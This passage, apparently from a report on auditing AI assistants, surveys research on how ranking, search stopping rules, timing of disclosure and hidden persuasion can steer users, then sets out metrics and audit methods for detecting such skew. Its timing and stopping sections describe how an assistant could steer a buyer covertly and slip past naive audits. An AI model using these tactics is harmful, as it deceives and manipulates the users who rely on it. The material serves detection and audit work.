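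| Experiment | Starting share | Final share | Increase in supporters | Percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and Li, AI | 50.4% | 63.0% | 25% | 13 | 1.7 |
| Epstein and Li, fracking | 47.6% | 62.2% | 31% | 15 | 1.8 |
| Epstein and Li, sexual orientation | 53.6% | 63.1% | 18% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Salvi and colleagues, placement in search | 20% | 22.4% | 12% | 2 | 1.2 |
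| Salvi and colleagues, placement in chat | 20% | 26.8% | 34% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Salvi and colleagues, persuasion in chat | 20% | 61.2% | 206% | 41 | 6.3 |

By Epstein's measure, the modest effect of placement in chat is a manipulation power of 34%, higher than any of the three results for biased rankings. Measured in odds, the effect matches the weakest of the three. Placement on the search page still had less effect than any of the biased rankings, and the study designs suggest several reasons.

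The most important difference is probably what the top of the list contained. In Epstein's experiment, Kadoodle's first page held the six results most favourable to one side, so anyone who stayed on it read a one-sided case. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so a book's place at the top was no reason to buy it. Their experiment tests whether people prefer whatever comes first, and Epstein's also tests whether people believe what they read.

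The effect of ranking also depends on the kind of question. Someone who wants to know whether fracking is safe treats each article as evidence about a single answer, so several articles on the same side reinforce one another. Articles don't reinforce one another in this way when the question is one of taste, such as which novels are enjoyable.

The participants also differed in how much they already cared about the choice. Epstein and Li excluded anyone with strong beliefs, whereas Salvi and colleagues accepted only people who read e-books at least one or two days in a typical week, and such people tend to know what they like. Salvi's participants also expected to receive the book they picked, while Epstein and Li's were Americans choosing an Australian prime minister in an online survey, so they had nothing to lose by following the search results.

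The hospital buyer is more like the people in Epstein's experiments, since the device is unfamiliar and the studies are evidence about a single question. But a buyer who will spend real money and answer for the decision may read further down the list than someone filling in a survey, and no experiment described here tested such a person. The order probably matters little if the buyer reads all five studies, but an assistant that ranks them in effect chooses the evidence for a buyer who reads only the first two.

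### What readers notice

In his Senate testimony, Epstein said that very few people typically notice the bias in a ranking, and cited an Indian study in which 99.5% of participants showed no awareness of it. His later article with Li reports higher rates of awareness, with 38.2% of participants noticing bias in the AI experiment, 50.3% in the fracking experiment and 28.6% in the one on sexual orientation.

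One reason for the gap is masking, which Epstein and Li did not use. The researcher places one result for the other side in third or fourth position so that the list looks less uniform. In the imitation of Alexa with four answers, making the second answer favour the opponent cut reports of bias from 23.5% to 5.1%, yet support for the favoured candidate rose by almost exactly as much as when all four answers favoured him. With six answers, masking cut reports of bias from 40.7% to 7.1%, but it also reduced the increase in support from 65.8% to 50.0%.

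Epstein's group asks participants whether anything "bothered" them, then looks for words such as "bias" or "skewed" in their replies. This avoids suggesting bias to participants, but it misses anyone who noticed the bias and didn't mind it. Draws and colleagues asked people to rate the diversity of viewpoints in their search results. People gave about the same ratings whether one side's five results all came before the other side's or the two sides were mixed.

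Salvi and colleagues asked participants directly whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. They scored each person's accuracy as the share of the named books that were sponsored, or zero if the person had noticed nothing. Accuracy averaged 2.9% for placement in search and 3.6% for placement in chat. By calculation from these scores, roughly one person in ten in each group suspected something, but most of the books they named were not sponsored. Persuasion was easier to spot, with an average accuracy of 17.9%. Only 22.3% of people noticed it, but those who did usually named the right books. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, accuracy fell to 9.5%, and 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book.

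Noticing the bias does not reliably protect people from it. In one of Epstein's experiments with biased search results, support for the favoured candidate rose by 68.8% among people who noticed the bias and by 39.5% among those who did not. He attributes this to trust in computers. A simpler explanation is that people who open more of the one-sided pages have more chances both to notice the bias and to be persuaded. With four spoken answers, the pattern reversed, and support rose by 21.7% among those who noticed and by 75.0% among those who did not. With six answers, there was no clear difference.

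Telling people about the promotion had little effect either. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled each of those books "Sponsored". Accuracy rose to 35.1%, but 55.5% of the group still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning. At the end of the experiment, participants could swap their book for a dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, but most of those who had wanted their book still kept it.

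## Timing: when to stop searching and when to speak

An assistant decides how long to search, when to report, and what to put at the top of a list. These decisions can steer a user even if the assistant shows every document it finds.

### Stopping when the evidence looks good

Suppose the hospital buyer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that device A is the better choice, and will buy it once that estimate reaches 50%. The assistant looks up one study at a time and shows each one to the buyer immediately. Neither knows in advance whether the next study will support device A.

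A rational reader's current belief equals the average of what they might believe after the next study, weighted by probability. A reader who expected to become more convinced on average should already be more convinced. If each study doubles or halves the odds, a favourable one takes this buyer from 30% to 46% and an unfavourable one takes them down to 18%. The chances of the two are 43% and 57%, so the average is still 30%.

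The assistant can't change this average, but it can choose when to stop searching. Suppose the evidence comes in small steps, and the assistant searches until the buyer's belief either reaches 50% or falls to practically zero. If P is the chance of reaching 50% first, the average final belief is P × 50% + (1 − P) × 0. This must equal 30%, so P is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Out of 100 such buyers, 60 buy the device, although it is the better choice for only 30 of them. The prosecutor got the same result by designing an imprecise test, which this assistant doesn't need to do.

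The economists Brocas and Carrillo worked out the general case in *A Theory of Influence* (2005), later published as *Influence through ignorance* (2007). If a belief starts at p and the search ends when it reaches either a lower value L or a higher value H, the chance of reaching H first is (p − L)/(H − L). This chance doesn't depend on the quality of the individual documents. Better documents bring the belief to L or H sooner, but they don't change the chance of reaching either one first.

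Scepticism can protect the buyer when an assistant hides a study, but not when it stops searching. An assistant that stops searching knows only what the buyer knows, so the buyer can't infer anything about the device from the assistant's decision to stop.

The assistant will sometimes stop searching after bad news. Suppose the buyer declines if their belief is below 20%, runs a trial if it is between 20% and 50%, and buys once it reaches 50%. If the assistant keeps searching until the belief reaches 50% or zero, it gets a sale 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. If it also stops at 20%, it gets a sale one-third of the time and a trial the rest of the time. A sponsor who values a trial at more than 40% of a sale does better with the second rule. Under that rule, two-thirds of searches end just after bad news, so an auditor who looks only for searches that end on good news would miss most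 of them.

Stopping has this effect because the buyer's decision changes abruptly when its confidence crosses a threshold. If a hospital bought devices in proportion to its confidence, the average number it bought would be the same under any stopping rule.

### Deadlines, fixed search lengths and second opinions

The 60% figure assumes that each study shifts the buyer's belief only slightly and that the assistant can search without limit. If each study instead doubles or halves the odds, the buyer needs two more favourable studies than unfavourable ones, which takes the belief past 50% to 63%. The assistant can then succeed at most 0.3/0.63 of the time, or 47.5%. The table gives the share of buyers who buy when the number of studies is limited.

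| Number of studies | The assistant must show them all | The assistant may stop earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 30% |
| 10 | 29% | 41% |
| 20 | 30% | 46% |
| Unlimited | 30% | 47.5% |

A deadline, or an operator's cap on the number of searches, weakens the effect of letting the assistant choose when to stop but doesn't remove it. Fixing the search length in advance does, because the assistant no longer has that choice. If the assistant must show all 20 studies, about 3 buyers in 100 buy a device that is the worse choice, compared with 17 in 100 if it can stop at any point. Letting it stop at any point also has a small advantage, since only 1 buyer in 100 misses out on a better device, compared with 3 in 100 when it must show every study.

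Buyers who can check for themselves are harder to influence. Suppose a right purchase gains as much as a wrong one loses, and the buyer can find out for certain which it would be at a tenth of that amount. A buyer who is less than 90% sure would rather pay for the check than buy on trust. The assistant therefore has to raise the buyer's belief to 90%, and with small steps its chance of success falls from 60% to 0.3/0.9, or 33%. If checking cost nothing, that chance would fall to 30%, the share of buyers for whom the device is better. Brocas and Carrillo found the same pattern in their model. Competing sources also weaken the effect and can remove it, according to a USC news release on their work.

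A buyer can also set a standard in advance. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research on a drug and a regulator that decides whether to approve it. If the company can apply only once, it stops as soon as the evidence is good enough for approval, or gives up when the results are so poor that more research isn't worth the cost. A regulator that commits to a stricter standard before the research begins gets full information if research is free and nobody minds waiting. When research is expensive, a very strict standard backfires because the company gives up sooner.

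Searching takes an assistant little effort, so a strict standard should work fairly well. If the hospital had a rule against buying below 95%, the assistant would succeed only 32% of the time. The hospital would have to be bound by the rule, though, because making an exception at 60% would give the assistant a reason to stop searching at that point.

### First and last impressions

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't matter, because doubling the odds and then halving them gives the same result as halving and then doubling them. But order often affects people's judgments. Psychologists call this primacy when the first items count most and recency when the last ones do.

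In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model of when the first item a person reads has more influence and when the last one does. In the model, evidence against a claim removes a share of the reader's current belief, and evidence for it closes a share of the gap between that belief and certainty. Suppose both shares are one half and the reader starts at 50%. Evidence for the claim followed by evidence against it takes the belief to 75% and then to 37.5%. The reverse order takes it to 25% and then to 62.5%, so the last item has more influence. If both items support the claim, their order makes no difference.

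Later tests support this part of the model. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found a recency effect when the evidence was mixed, and a stronger one when the items were further apart in value. Training the participants didn't remove the effect.

Hogarth and Einhorn also expected the timing of the judgement to matter. People who revise their opinion after every item should show recency. People who judge once at the end should show primacy if the task is short and simple, but recency if it is complex.

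Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested whether the order of evidence affects judgements of guilt. In their experiment, 159 people read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence about a criminal case. When participants gave a judgement after every piece, they put the probability of guilt at 67% if they read the prosecution's evidence last and 48% if they read the defence's last. When they judged only after each complete set, the order made no detectable difference, even though the task was complex. A second experiment, in which people judged the first set piece by piece and the second as a whole, also found no clear difference. If this carries over to assistants, users will give the last finding more weight when an assistant reports each finding as it arrives and asks for a reaction than when it sends a single summary.

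People may also give more weight to the latest items when the evidence is spread over weeks. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, had 186 people judge from 24 episodes whether a fictitious medicine made a symptom worse. The link was strong in one half of the episodes and absent in the other. When the episodes came about 15 seconds apart, people weighted the two halves about equally. When they came once a day, people gave more weight to the later half on four of five measures, by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. However, the fast and slow versions did not differ significantly on any of the five measures, so the evidence that spacing has an effect is weak.

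*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, summarising earlier experiments, reports that later items usually influence people more when they give their judgement soon after the last one (recency). If enough time passes before they judge, the earlier items have more influence (primacy).

First impressions are strongest when people go on to look for information themselves. *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) studied opinions on US health care reform among 547 people. In earlier experiments of this kind, participants saw only what the researchers gave them, and the most recent message usually prevailed. When Druckman and colleagues let people choose what else to read between messages, the first message dominated and people rejected the later one. The effect was as large as when the researchers repeated the first message several times. They propose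 that this happened because people looked for material that agreed with the opinion they had just formed.

None of these experiments used an AI assistant. They suggest that the first answer matters most to a user who asks follow-up questions, while the latest update may matter more to one who only reads what arrives. An assistant could strengthen the first answer's effect, because it takes most of its search terms from the earlier conversation. A first answer about benefits may lead to more searches about benefits, even if the user isn't trying to confirm anything.

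### Choosing the moment

Until recently, an assistant spoke only when asked, so the user chose the moment. Some assistants now send updates unprompted. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, does research overnight based on a user's past chats and presents short updates in the morning. CC, an experimental Google agent launched that December, emails a daily briefing based on the user's mail, calendar and files. Assistants like these decide whether to raise something and on which day.

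Raising a matter just before a deadline leaves no time to check it. When the buyer can easily check device A, they will buy it without checking only if they are at least 90% confident in it. If the assistant first mentions device A an hour before the budget closes, the buyer can no longer check and will buy at 50% confidence. This raises the assistant's chance of success from 33% back to 60%, with the same evidence and the same buyer.

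Bad news can also arrive too late. Suppose an assistant finds three favourable studies and two unfavourable ones on Monday. It sends the favourable ones that day, the buyer signs on Tuesday, and the assistant sends the unfavourable ones on Wednesday. An auditor who only counts the week's documents will find that the assistant passed on everything, and will miss the delay.

Even if the buyer can still cancel, the earlier decision may affect how they read the new studies. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict that influenced their final one.

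Delay can influence people even if they know about it and reason perfectly. *Beeps* (Ely, 2017) describes a worker who stops to check email when a new message seems likely enough. Suppose messages arrive at random, one an hour on average, and the worker checks once the probability that one is waiting passes 50%. Without an alert, that happens after 42 minutes. With a beep that sounds as soon as a message arrives, the worker carries on until the first message, which takes 60 minutes on average.

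Someone who wants the worker to keep working can do better by delaying every beep by 42 minutes. A worker who has heard no beep then knows that no message arrived more than 42 minutes ago, and the chance that one has arrived since is never above 50%. The worker therefore carries on until the beep, which comes after 102 minutes on average. A supplier could delay safety warnings about a device in the same way. A hospital that knows warnings will come eventually is reassured by silence and keeps using the device for longer.

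Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, found that the best way to make someone put off a decision is to promise to disclose everything after a delay. An adviser who can't commit to this in advance can make the promise credible only if their interests are close to the decision-maker's. Software may be able to make it more credible than a human adviser can, since an operator can program the delay in advance. But an adviser who wants a quick decision and can't commit to staying quiet discloses at once, so a long delay points mainly to a sponsor who gains from waiting.

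Delaying information may also benefit users as a group. Knoepfle and Salmi (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, studied people who put off trying a new technology so that they can learn from others' experience, which fails if everyone waits. The best policy for the group discloses bad news at once and delays good news, because people then have less reason to wait. An auditor who finds that an assistant delays some items therefore needs to know which items it delays and who benefits.

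These results concern ideal reasoners, and there is little direct evidence. *Pushing Notifications as Dynamic Information Design* treats phone notifications as the same kind of problem. Experiments on notifications have mostly measured how people respond to interruptions, not whether different timing would have changed their choices. Testing that for an AI assistant would require randomising when it raises a matter and recording what users decide. None of the experiments described here did this.

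### What the record must contain

To recover any of this, an auditor needs more than a list of the documents the user eventually received. The record must include the time of every query, result, page opened and message sent, all from the same clock. It must also include the time of the user's decision and of any deadline the assistant knew about. The auditor can then compare how long favourable and unfavourable items waited before delivery, and how many arrived too late to matter.

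To detect steering by stopping, the auditor needs the whole search in order, including the limit on its length and the results just before it ended. In Henry and Ottaviani's benchmark, a planner who weighs everyone's interests stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction, so stopping after strong evidence is not suspicious in itself. It is more suspicious if an assistant regularly stops as soon as the evidence favours a sponsor's product but keeps searching when the evidence against it is equally strong. Henry and Ottaviani also note that a researcher who sees the results privately, but can prove them, gains nothing from the secrecy if the evaluator can see how long the research lasted.

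The record must also show what information the assistant had at each moment. This requires saving a copy of each page as the assistant read it, because the page may have changed by the time of the audit. For an assistant that sends briefings, the record must include the items it considered but held back, with the date it found each one, the reason for holding it and the date of release, if any. The record should also include days when the assistant sent nothing, since a user may have taken the silence to mean there was no news.

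## What counts as a neutral result, and how skew is scored

Even with a complete record of a search, the auditor needs a reference policy to judge whether the assistant favoured device A. This policy defines what a fair answer would have looked like. Choosing one was easy for the evenly split pool of 20 equally good studies, but when the pool is lopsided, different reference policies can count very different answers as fair.

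### Five reference policies

For example, a pool might contain 100 studies of device A, with 90 in favour and 10 against. The favourable studies have 50 patients each, and the unfavourable ones have 1,050. The assistant shows three favourable studies and two unfavourable ones.

| Reference policy | Expected share of favourable studies | Tilt of the assistant's list |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time for each side | 50% | +10 points |
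| Make-up of the candidate pool | 90% | −30 points |
| Weight of the evidence, by number of patients | 30% | +30 points |
| Another search system, which shows four favourable studies out of five | 80% | −20 points |
| The buyer's own criteria, which exclude studies with fewer than 500 patients | 0% | +60 points |

The same list favours the device by three of these standards and disfavours it by the other two. An auditor has to choose the standard before seeing the list, because choosing it afterwards would allow either verdict.

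Equal time suits open questions. Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, used it to test Google and Bing news search on 57 controversial questions, such as whether abortion should be legal. They argued that science can't settle many of these questions, and that labelling every page in the pool would have cost too much. They avoided topics like the flat Earth, where equal time would make a baseless view look credible. Evidence can settle whether a device works, so equal time is hard to defend for the hospital buyer.

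Using the make-up of the pool as the neutral standard gives every document equal weight, so anyone who publishes enough small studies or web pages can shift the standard. The standard also depends on which documents the auditor includes in the pool, which is hard to decide when the assistant writes its own queries.

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question by fixed rules and weighs it by quality, so weak studies count less than strong ones. But even if a review finds that device A is worse, the auditor must still decide whether a fair assistant would show 30% favourable studies or none. The table assumes that each side's share of the studies shown should match its share of the patients.

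Using another search system as the standard is easy, but Gezici and colleagues object that that system may be biased too. Search systems also differ a great deal for ordinary reasons. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared the websites that AI systems cited with those in Google's top ten results and found little overlap for any of the AI systems.

The user's own criteria best fit the definition of steering, because steering is defined relative to the user's objective. But few users state their criteria in full, so the auditor has to fill the gaps. In the example, a minimum of 500 patients happens to exclude every favourable study, which a buyer who named that figure casually might not have intended.

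Comparing two versions of an assistant avoids part of the problem. If an assistant shows 80% favourable studies with a sponsor and 60% without one, the difference is 20 percentage points under every policy in the table, because the expected share cancels out. The auditor then knows that the sponsor made a difference, but not which version was fair.

### Separating the material from the ranking

Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, separated the skew that comes from the available material from the skew that the ranking adds. Each item gets a score s between −1 and 1 for the side it takes. For device A, a favourable study can count as +1 and an unfavourable one as −1. Input bias is the average score of all n items that match the query, which is what users would see on average if the system showed them matching items at random:

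IB = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Output bias gives more weight to the top of the list. It takes the average score of the first item, then of the first two, and so on down to rank r, and averages the results:

OB = (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bᵣ) / r, where Bₖ is the average score of the first k items

Ranking bias is the difference between the two, OB − IB.

From the earlier, evenly split pool of 20 equally good studies, the assistant's query retrieves ten, six favourable and four unfavourable, so the input bias is 0.2. The assistant shows five of them in this order: favourable, favourable, unfavourable, favourable, unfavourable. The running averages are 1, 1, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.2. Their mean is the output bias, 0.61, and subtracting the input bias gives a ranking bias of 0.41.

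Favourable studies make up 60% of both the five studies and the ten results, so the ranking bias comes entirely from the order of the five. The remaining 0.2 comes from the query, because the full pool averages zero. An auditor who treats the ten results as the pool will miss the query's contribution. A single list is weak evidence, though, because shuffling these five studies at random would produce an output bias of 0.61 or more one time in five.

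Kulshrestha and colleagues applied the method to Twitter search during a week of US presidential primary debates in December 2015. They compared the top 20 results for 25 queries with all the matching tweets, more than 8 million in total. Positive scores indicated a Democratic lean and negative scores a Republican one. Tweets matching "Jeb Bush" averaged 0.09, but the top results scored −0.31. For "Hillary Clinton", the figures were 0.03 and 0.21.

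The wording of the query also mattered. Tweets with the hashtag #democraticdebate averaged 0.19 and those with #demdebate averaged 0.56, although both referred to the same event.

Much of Twitter's ranking bias may have come from popularity. Ranking the tweets about Bush purely by retweets gave a ranking bias of −0.46, close to the −0.40 of Twitter's own ranking.

The same split works for written answers. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave language models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning news article on the same issue, then counted how many of each article's slanted facts appeared in the answer. For four older models, the share repeated was 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points higher for the right-leaning article than for the centrist one. Chance could explain each of these gaps, and several newer models repeated the centrist article's slanted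 facts most.

Lai and colleagues also found that an answer can score better by including less information. One form of retraining cut the proportion of slanted facts in a model's answers to a third, but the answers also lost about half of the neutral information they had covered. An auditor who scores only slant would count this as an improvement.

### Weighting by position

Kulshrestha and colleagues' output bias is one of several ways to weight a list by exposure. A common alternative is the logarithmic discount, which Gezici and colleagues used in one of their scores. It divides each item's score by the logarithm of its position i plus one:

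Score = Σ sᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Dividing the result by the sum of the weights keeps it between −1 and 1. The table applies four sets of weights, including the exposures of 40% to 8% from the hospital example, to the assistant's five studies.

| Position | Study | Equal weights | Logarithmic discount | Hospital buyers' exposure | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favourable | 20% | 34% | 40% | 46% |
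| 2 | Favourable | 20% | 21% | 24% | 26% |
| 3 | Unfavourable | 20% | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | Favourable | 20% | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| 5 | Unfavourable | 20% | 13% | 8% | 4% |
| **Score** | | **0.20** | **0.40** | **0.52** | **0.61** |

The same list scores three times as high with the last set of weights as with the first. The right weights depend on how people read. For a buyer who stops after two studies, the score would be 1. Scores from audits that used different weights are therefore not comparable.

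In a plain average across questions, a skew towards one side on one question cancels a skew towards the other side on another. Gezici and colleagues therefore also average the absolute values, which can't cancel. But absolute values count chance variation as skew, so an assistant that draws five studies at random from the even pool would score 0.33 on average with equal weights, not zero.

The auditor must also define the sides with the suspected motive in mind. Gezici and colleagues found that neither Google nor Bing favoured the "for" or "against" side overall, yet both favoured one political ideology. Scoring results as "for" or "against" did not reveal this because supporting a proposition is the liberal position on some questions and the conservative one on others. An auditor could miss a sponsor's influence in the same way. If the maker of device A pays for influence, buyers who ask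 about A may see praise while buyers who ask about its rival B see criticism. These effects cancel out if the auditor scores results as for or against the device in question, but add up if the auditor scores them as good or bad for the sponsor.

### Overlap between lists

Overlap measures need no labels, because they only count the documents two lists share. The Jaccard index divides that count by the number of different documents across the two lists. Two lists of five documents with three in common contain seven different documents, so their index is 3/7, or 0.43.

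The index falls when the lists differ in length. If one list has five pages and the other has those five plus 38 more, the index is only 0.12. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) therefore also reports containment, which divides the number of shared pages by the length of the shorter list and would be 1 in this example. Containment averaged just 0.021 across the AI search engines it compared, so the engines did cite different pages.

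Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to agreement near the top:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …), where A with subscript d is the share of the first d items that the lists have in common

The number p is the chance that a reader goes on to the next item. A common choice is 0.9, which implies that people read ten items on average. That is too many for a list of five, and two identical lists of five would score only 0.41 unless the auditor corrected for their length.

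Low overlap is normal even for a single system. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) tracked AI search results from January to March 2026 and found an average Jaccard index of 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next. For lists of equal length, only 50% to 60% of one day's sources appeared again the next day. Overlap also doesn't show whom a change helped. Two lists can share no documents and still be equally favourable to device A, while replacing one study out of five can raise the favourable share by 20 percentage points and leave the index at 0.67.

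### Scoring the order alone

Some scores compare the top of a list with the whole list. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju, 2020) subtracts one viewpoint's share of the whole list from its share of the first i results, then adds up the absolute differences with a logarithmic discount. This isolates the effect of order. But a list of five favourable studies scores zero, because its top is as one-sided as the rest.

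*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) presents a score of this kind that needs no human labels. The score, called DUO ("Discounted Uniformity of Perspectives"), measures indexical bias, the paper's term for skew in the order of documents. A language model writes eight articles on a question, four for each side. Software turns the articles into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds the direction along which they differ most. Each real search result then gets a score for its position along that direction.

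DUO measures how varied these scores are among the first two results, the first three and so on, and adds up the variances with a logarithmic discount. If V is this sum, then:

DUO = 1 − (V − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)

V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest sums that any order of the same documents can produce. DUO is therefore 0 for the most balanced order and 1 for the most skewed. If favourable studies score +1 and unfavourable ones −1, the assistant's five studies have a DUO of 0.67. Their DUO would be the same if every favourable study were unfavourable and vice versa, because reversing all the signs doesn't change the variance. Since DUO compares only different orders of the same documents, it can't detect whether an assistant left out the unfavourable studies.

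Ziems and colleagues tested whether DUO predicts changes in opinion. American adults rated their agreement with a statement from −3 to 3, saw up to ten search results in either the most balanced or the most skewed order, then rated it again. The researchers added a sign to DUO to show which side the order favoured. Among all participants, the signed score did not significantly predict the change in either the 200 trials with the artificial articles or the 225 with real web pages.

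DUO did predict opinion change among people who opened at least one result. In those 118 trials, a one-point increase in signed DUO went with a shift of 0.365 points towards the favoured side (p = 0.032). This fits the earlier evidence that order affects opinions by influencing what people open. But the result is fragile because the researchers randomised the order of results but not who clicked, so people who clicked on a skewed list may have differed from those who clicked on a balanced one.

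*Navigating the Thin Line* (Cau and Tintarev, 2024) reports that in a study of 257 people with strong opinions, 19% used the search page without selecting any results. The order of the links under an assistant's answer probably has little effect on someone who reads only the answer, so an auditor should score the order of the evidence in the answer itself.

### When the favoured document is simply better

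An assistant may show mostly favourable studies because those studies are better. Suppose the evenly split pool of 20 contains ten strong studies and ten weak ones, and eight of the strong ones are favourable. An assistant that ignores the conclusions and picks strong studies at random will show 80% favourable studies on average. Its tilt is 30 points when measured against the whole pool, but zero when measured against the strong studies. Skew is evidence of favouritism only when the auditor compares items of equal quality, either by grouping documents afterwards or by matching them on the user's requirements in advance.

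The auditor needs a measure of study quality that doesn't come from the assistant. The assistant's own relevance scores may already include a preference for the sponsor, and adjusting for them will hide it. Experts could instead rate each study's methods without seeing its results or knowing which studies the assistant chose.

*An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) shows how to test a ranking without knowing everything the system knew. If a system ranks only by expected quality, each item should turn out at least as good on average as the one directly below it, whichever groups the two belong to. Suppose favourable studies placed directly above unfavourable ones average 60 out of 100 for quality, and the unfavourable ones average 70. Swapping them would improve the list, so the system must have ranked by something other than expected quality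 or misjudged quality in a consistent direction.

Roth and colleagues tried this on a LinkedIn algorithm that decides whom to notify about jobs. When a woman ranked just above a man, the man tended to have the better outcome. A direct check of the algorithm's scores confirmed that they underrated men relative to women.

The test can miss a small bias. If neighbouring studies usually differ by ten points in quality, an assistant could give the sponsor's studies a two-point bonus and the higher-ranked study would still be better on average. When there are many candidates, the gaps between neighbours shrink and the test becomes more sensitive. If quality is measured by clicks, the auditor must also correct for position bias.

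### Errors in labelling

Most of these scores depend on someone deciding which side each document takes, and people often disagree. For example, they may disagree about a study that finds device A works better but causes more complications. When Lai and colleagues had five people judge whether facts were slanted, their agreement was equivalent to two judges agreeing about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kulshrestha and colleagues labelled tweets by their authors' politics instead of reading them. This worked fairly well for strongly partisan tweets but was not very informative for mild ones.

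Language models can label far more documents, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the effect of their mistakes. Let θ be the true share of favourable documents, q₁ the chance that the model labels a favourable document correctly and q₀ the same chance for an unfavourable one. The measured share is then, on average:

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

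Random labelling errors make a tilt look smaller than it is. If the model correctly labels 85% of favourable studies and 85% of unfavourable ones, an assistant that shows 70% favourable studies will appear to show 64%. A tilt of 20 points from a balanced reference then looks like 14, and the auditor needs about twice as many documents to detect it.

Systematic labelling errors can make a balanced list look tilted. If the model correctly labels 95% of favourable documents but only 75% of unfavourable ones, a balanced list will appear to be 60% favourable. Using the same model to label the pool helps, because the pool will also look 60% favourable and the false tilt will disappear. This works only if the model makes the same mistakes on both sets of documents. If the assistant tends to show polished manufacturers' pages that are easy to mistake for praise, the false tilt will remain.

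Errors in real labelling can be much larger. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% were against it. One model labelled only 27.9% as against and the other two 43.9%, because all three labelled too many tweets neutral. Stronger models may do better, but *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that labels from language models led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases across 37 labelling tasks, even with highly capable models.

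Checking only the total is not enough, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. One of Kotte's models labeled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, which was exactly the true share, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. If the true share rose to 60% and these error rates stayed the same, the model would label only about 51% as hate speech.

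Auditors can correct for these errors by labelling a sample by hand to estimate q₀ and q₁, then solving Lee and colleagues' formula for the true share:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the model's labels are 85% accurate, correcting for its errors brings a measured 64% back to 70%. With a hand-labelled sample of 100 documents from each side, the corrected 70% is uncertain by about 8 points either way, however many documents the model labels.

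Correcting for a grader's errors can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used a language model to grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The grader judged one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and applying the same correction to both put the worse model ahead. An auditor who compares an assistant with and without a sponsor should therefore hand-label a sample from each version and estimate the grader's error rates for each.

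## Audits from outside: repeated queries, simulated users and donated data

After choosing a reference policy and a way to score answers against it, an auditor still needs to obtain the answers. Without access to the company's records, the auditor can either question the assistant directly or collect the answers it has given other people. Researchers who studied search engines and video sites developed four methods for this: repeated queries, simulated users, paired accounts and donated data.

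### Repeated queries

In the simplest audit, the auditor asks "Should our hospital buy device A?" 20 times, each time in a fresh browser session without an account, and records the studies in each answer. Because the wording and location stay the same and there is no user history, differences between the answers come from the system. The model's output is partly random, the search index changes, and companies test different versions on different visitors. Spreading the requests over several days and averaging the results removes much of this noise.

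A single answer can be very unrepresentative. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues put 117 product questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews in September 2026, three times each. The questions came from published logs of real chatbot conversations. One ChatGPT answer displayed 2.65 different websites on average, but three answers to the same question together displayed 5.56. Only 18% of all the products recommended across two ChatGPT answers to the same question appeared in both. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

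Repeated anonymous queries can't show how the assistant responds to users it has information about. If a sponsor pays to influence hospital buyers, an anonymous visitor may never see the effect. The results also hold only for the wordings the auditor tried.

### Simulated users

A simulated user, or sock puppet, builds up a history before the auditor measures anything. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had each scripted account watch 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right, for up to 30 minutes per video. Each account then used one method to try to get rid of the topic. Clicking "Not interested" on recommended videos worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average.

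An auditor could write a similar script that sends an assistant questions about surgical equipment for two weeks and then sends a question about device A. The auditor would know everything the account had done, which is never true of a real person's account. The same noise remains, and the company may recognise the script.

The bigger weakness is that the script may not behave like any real user. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) warn in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that a scripted account can end up watching far more extreme content than any real user does.

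### Paired accounts and a control

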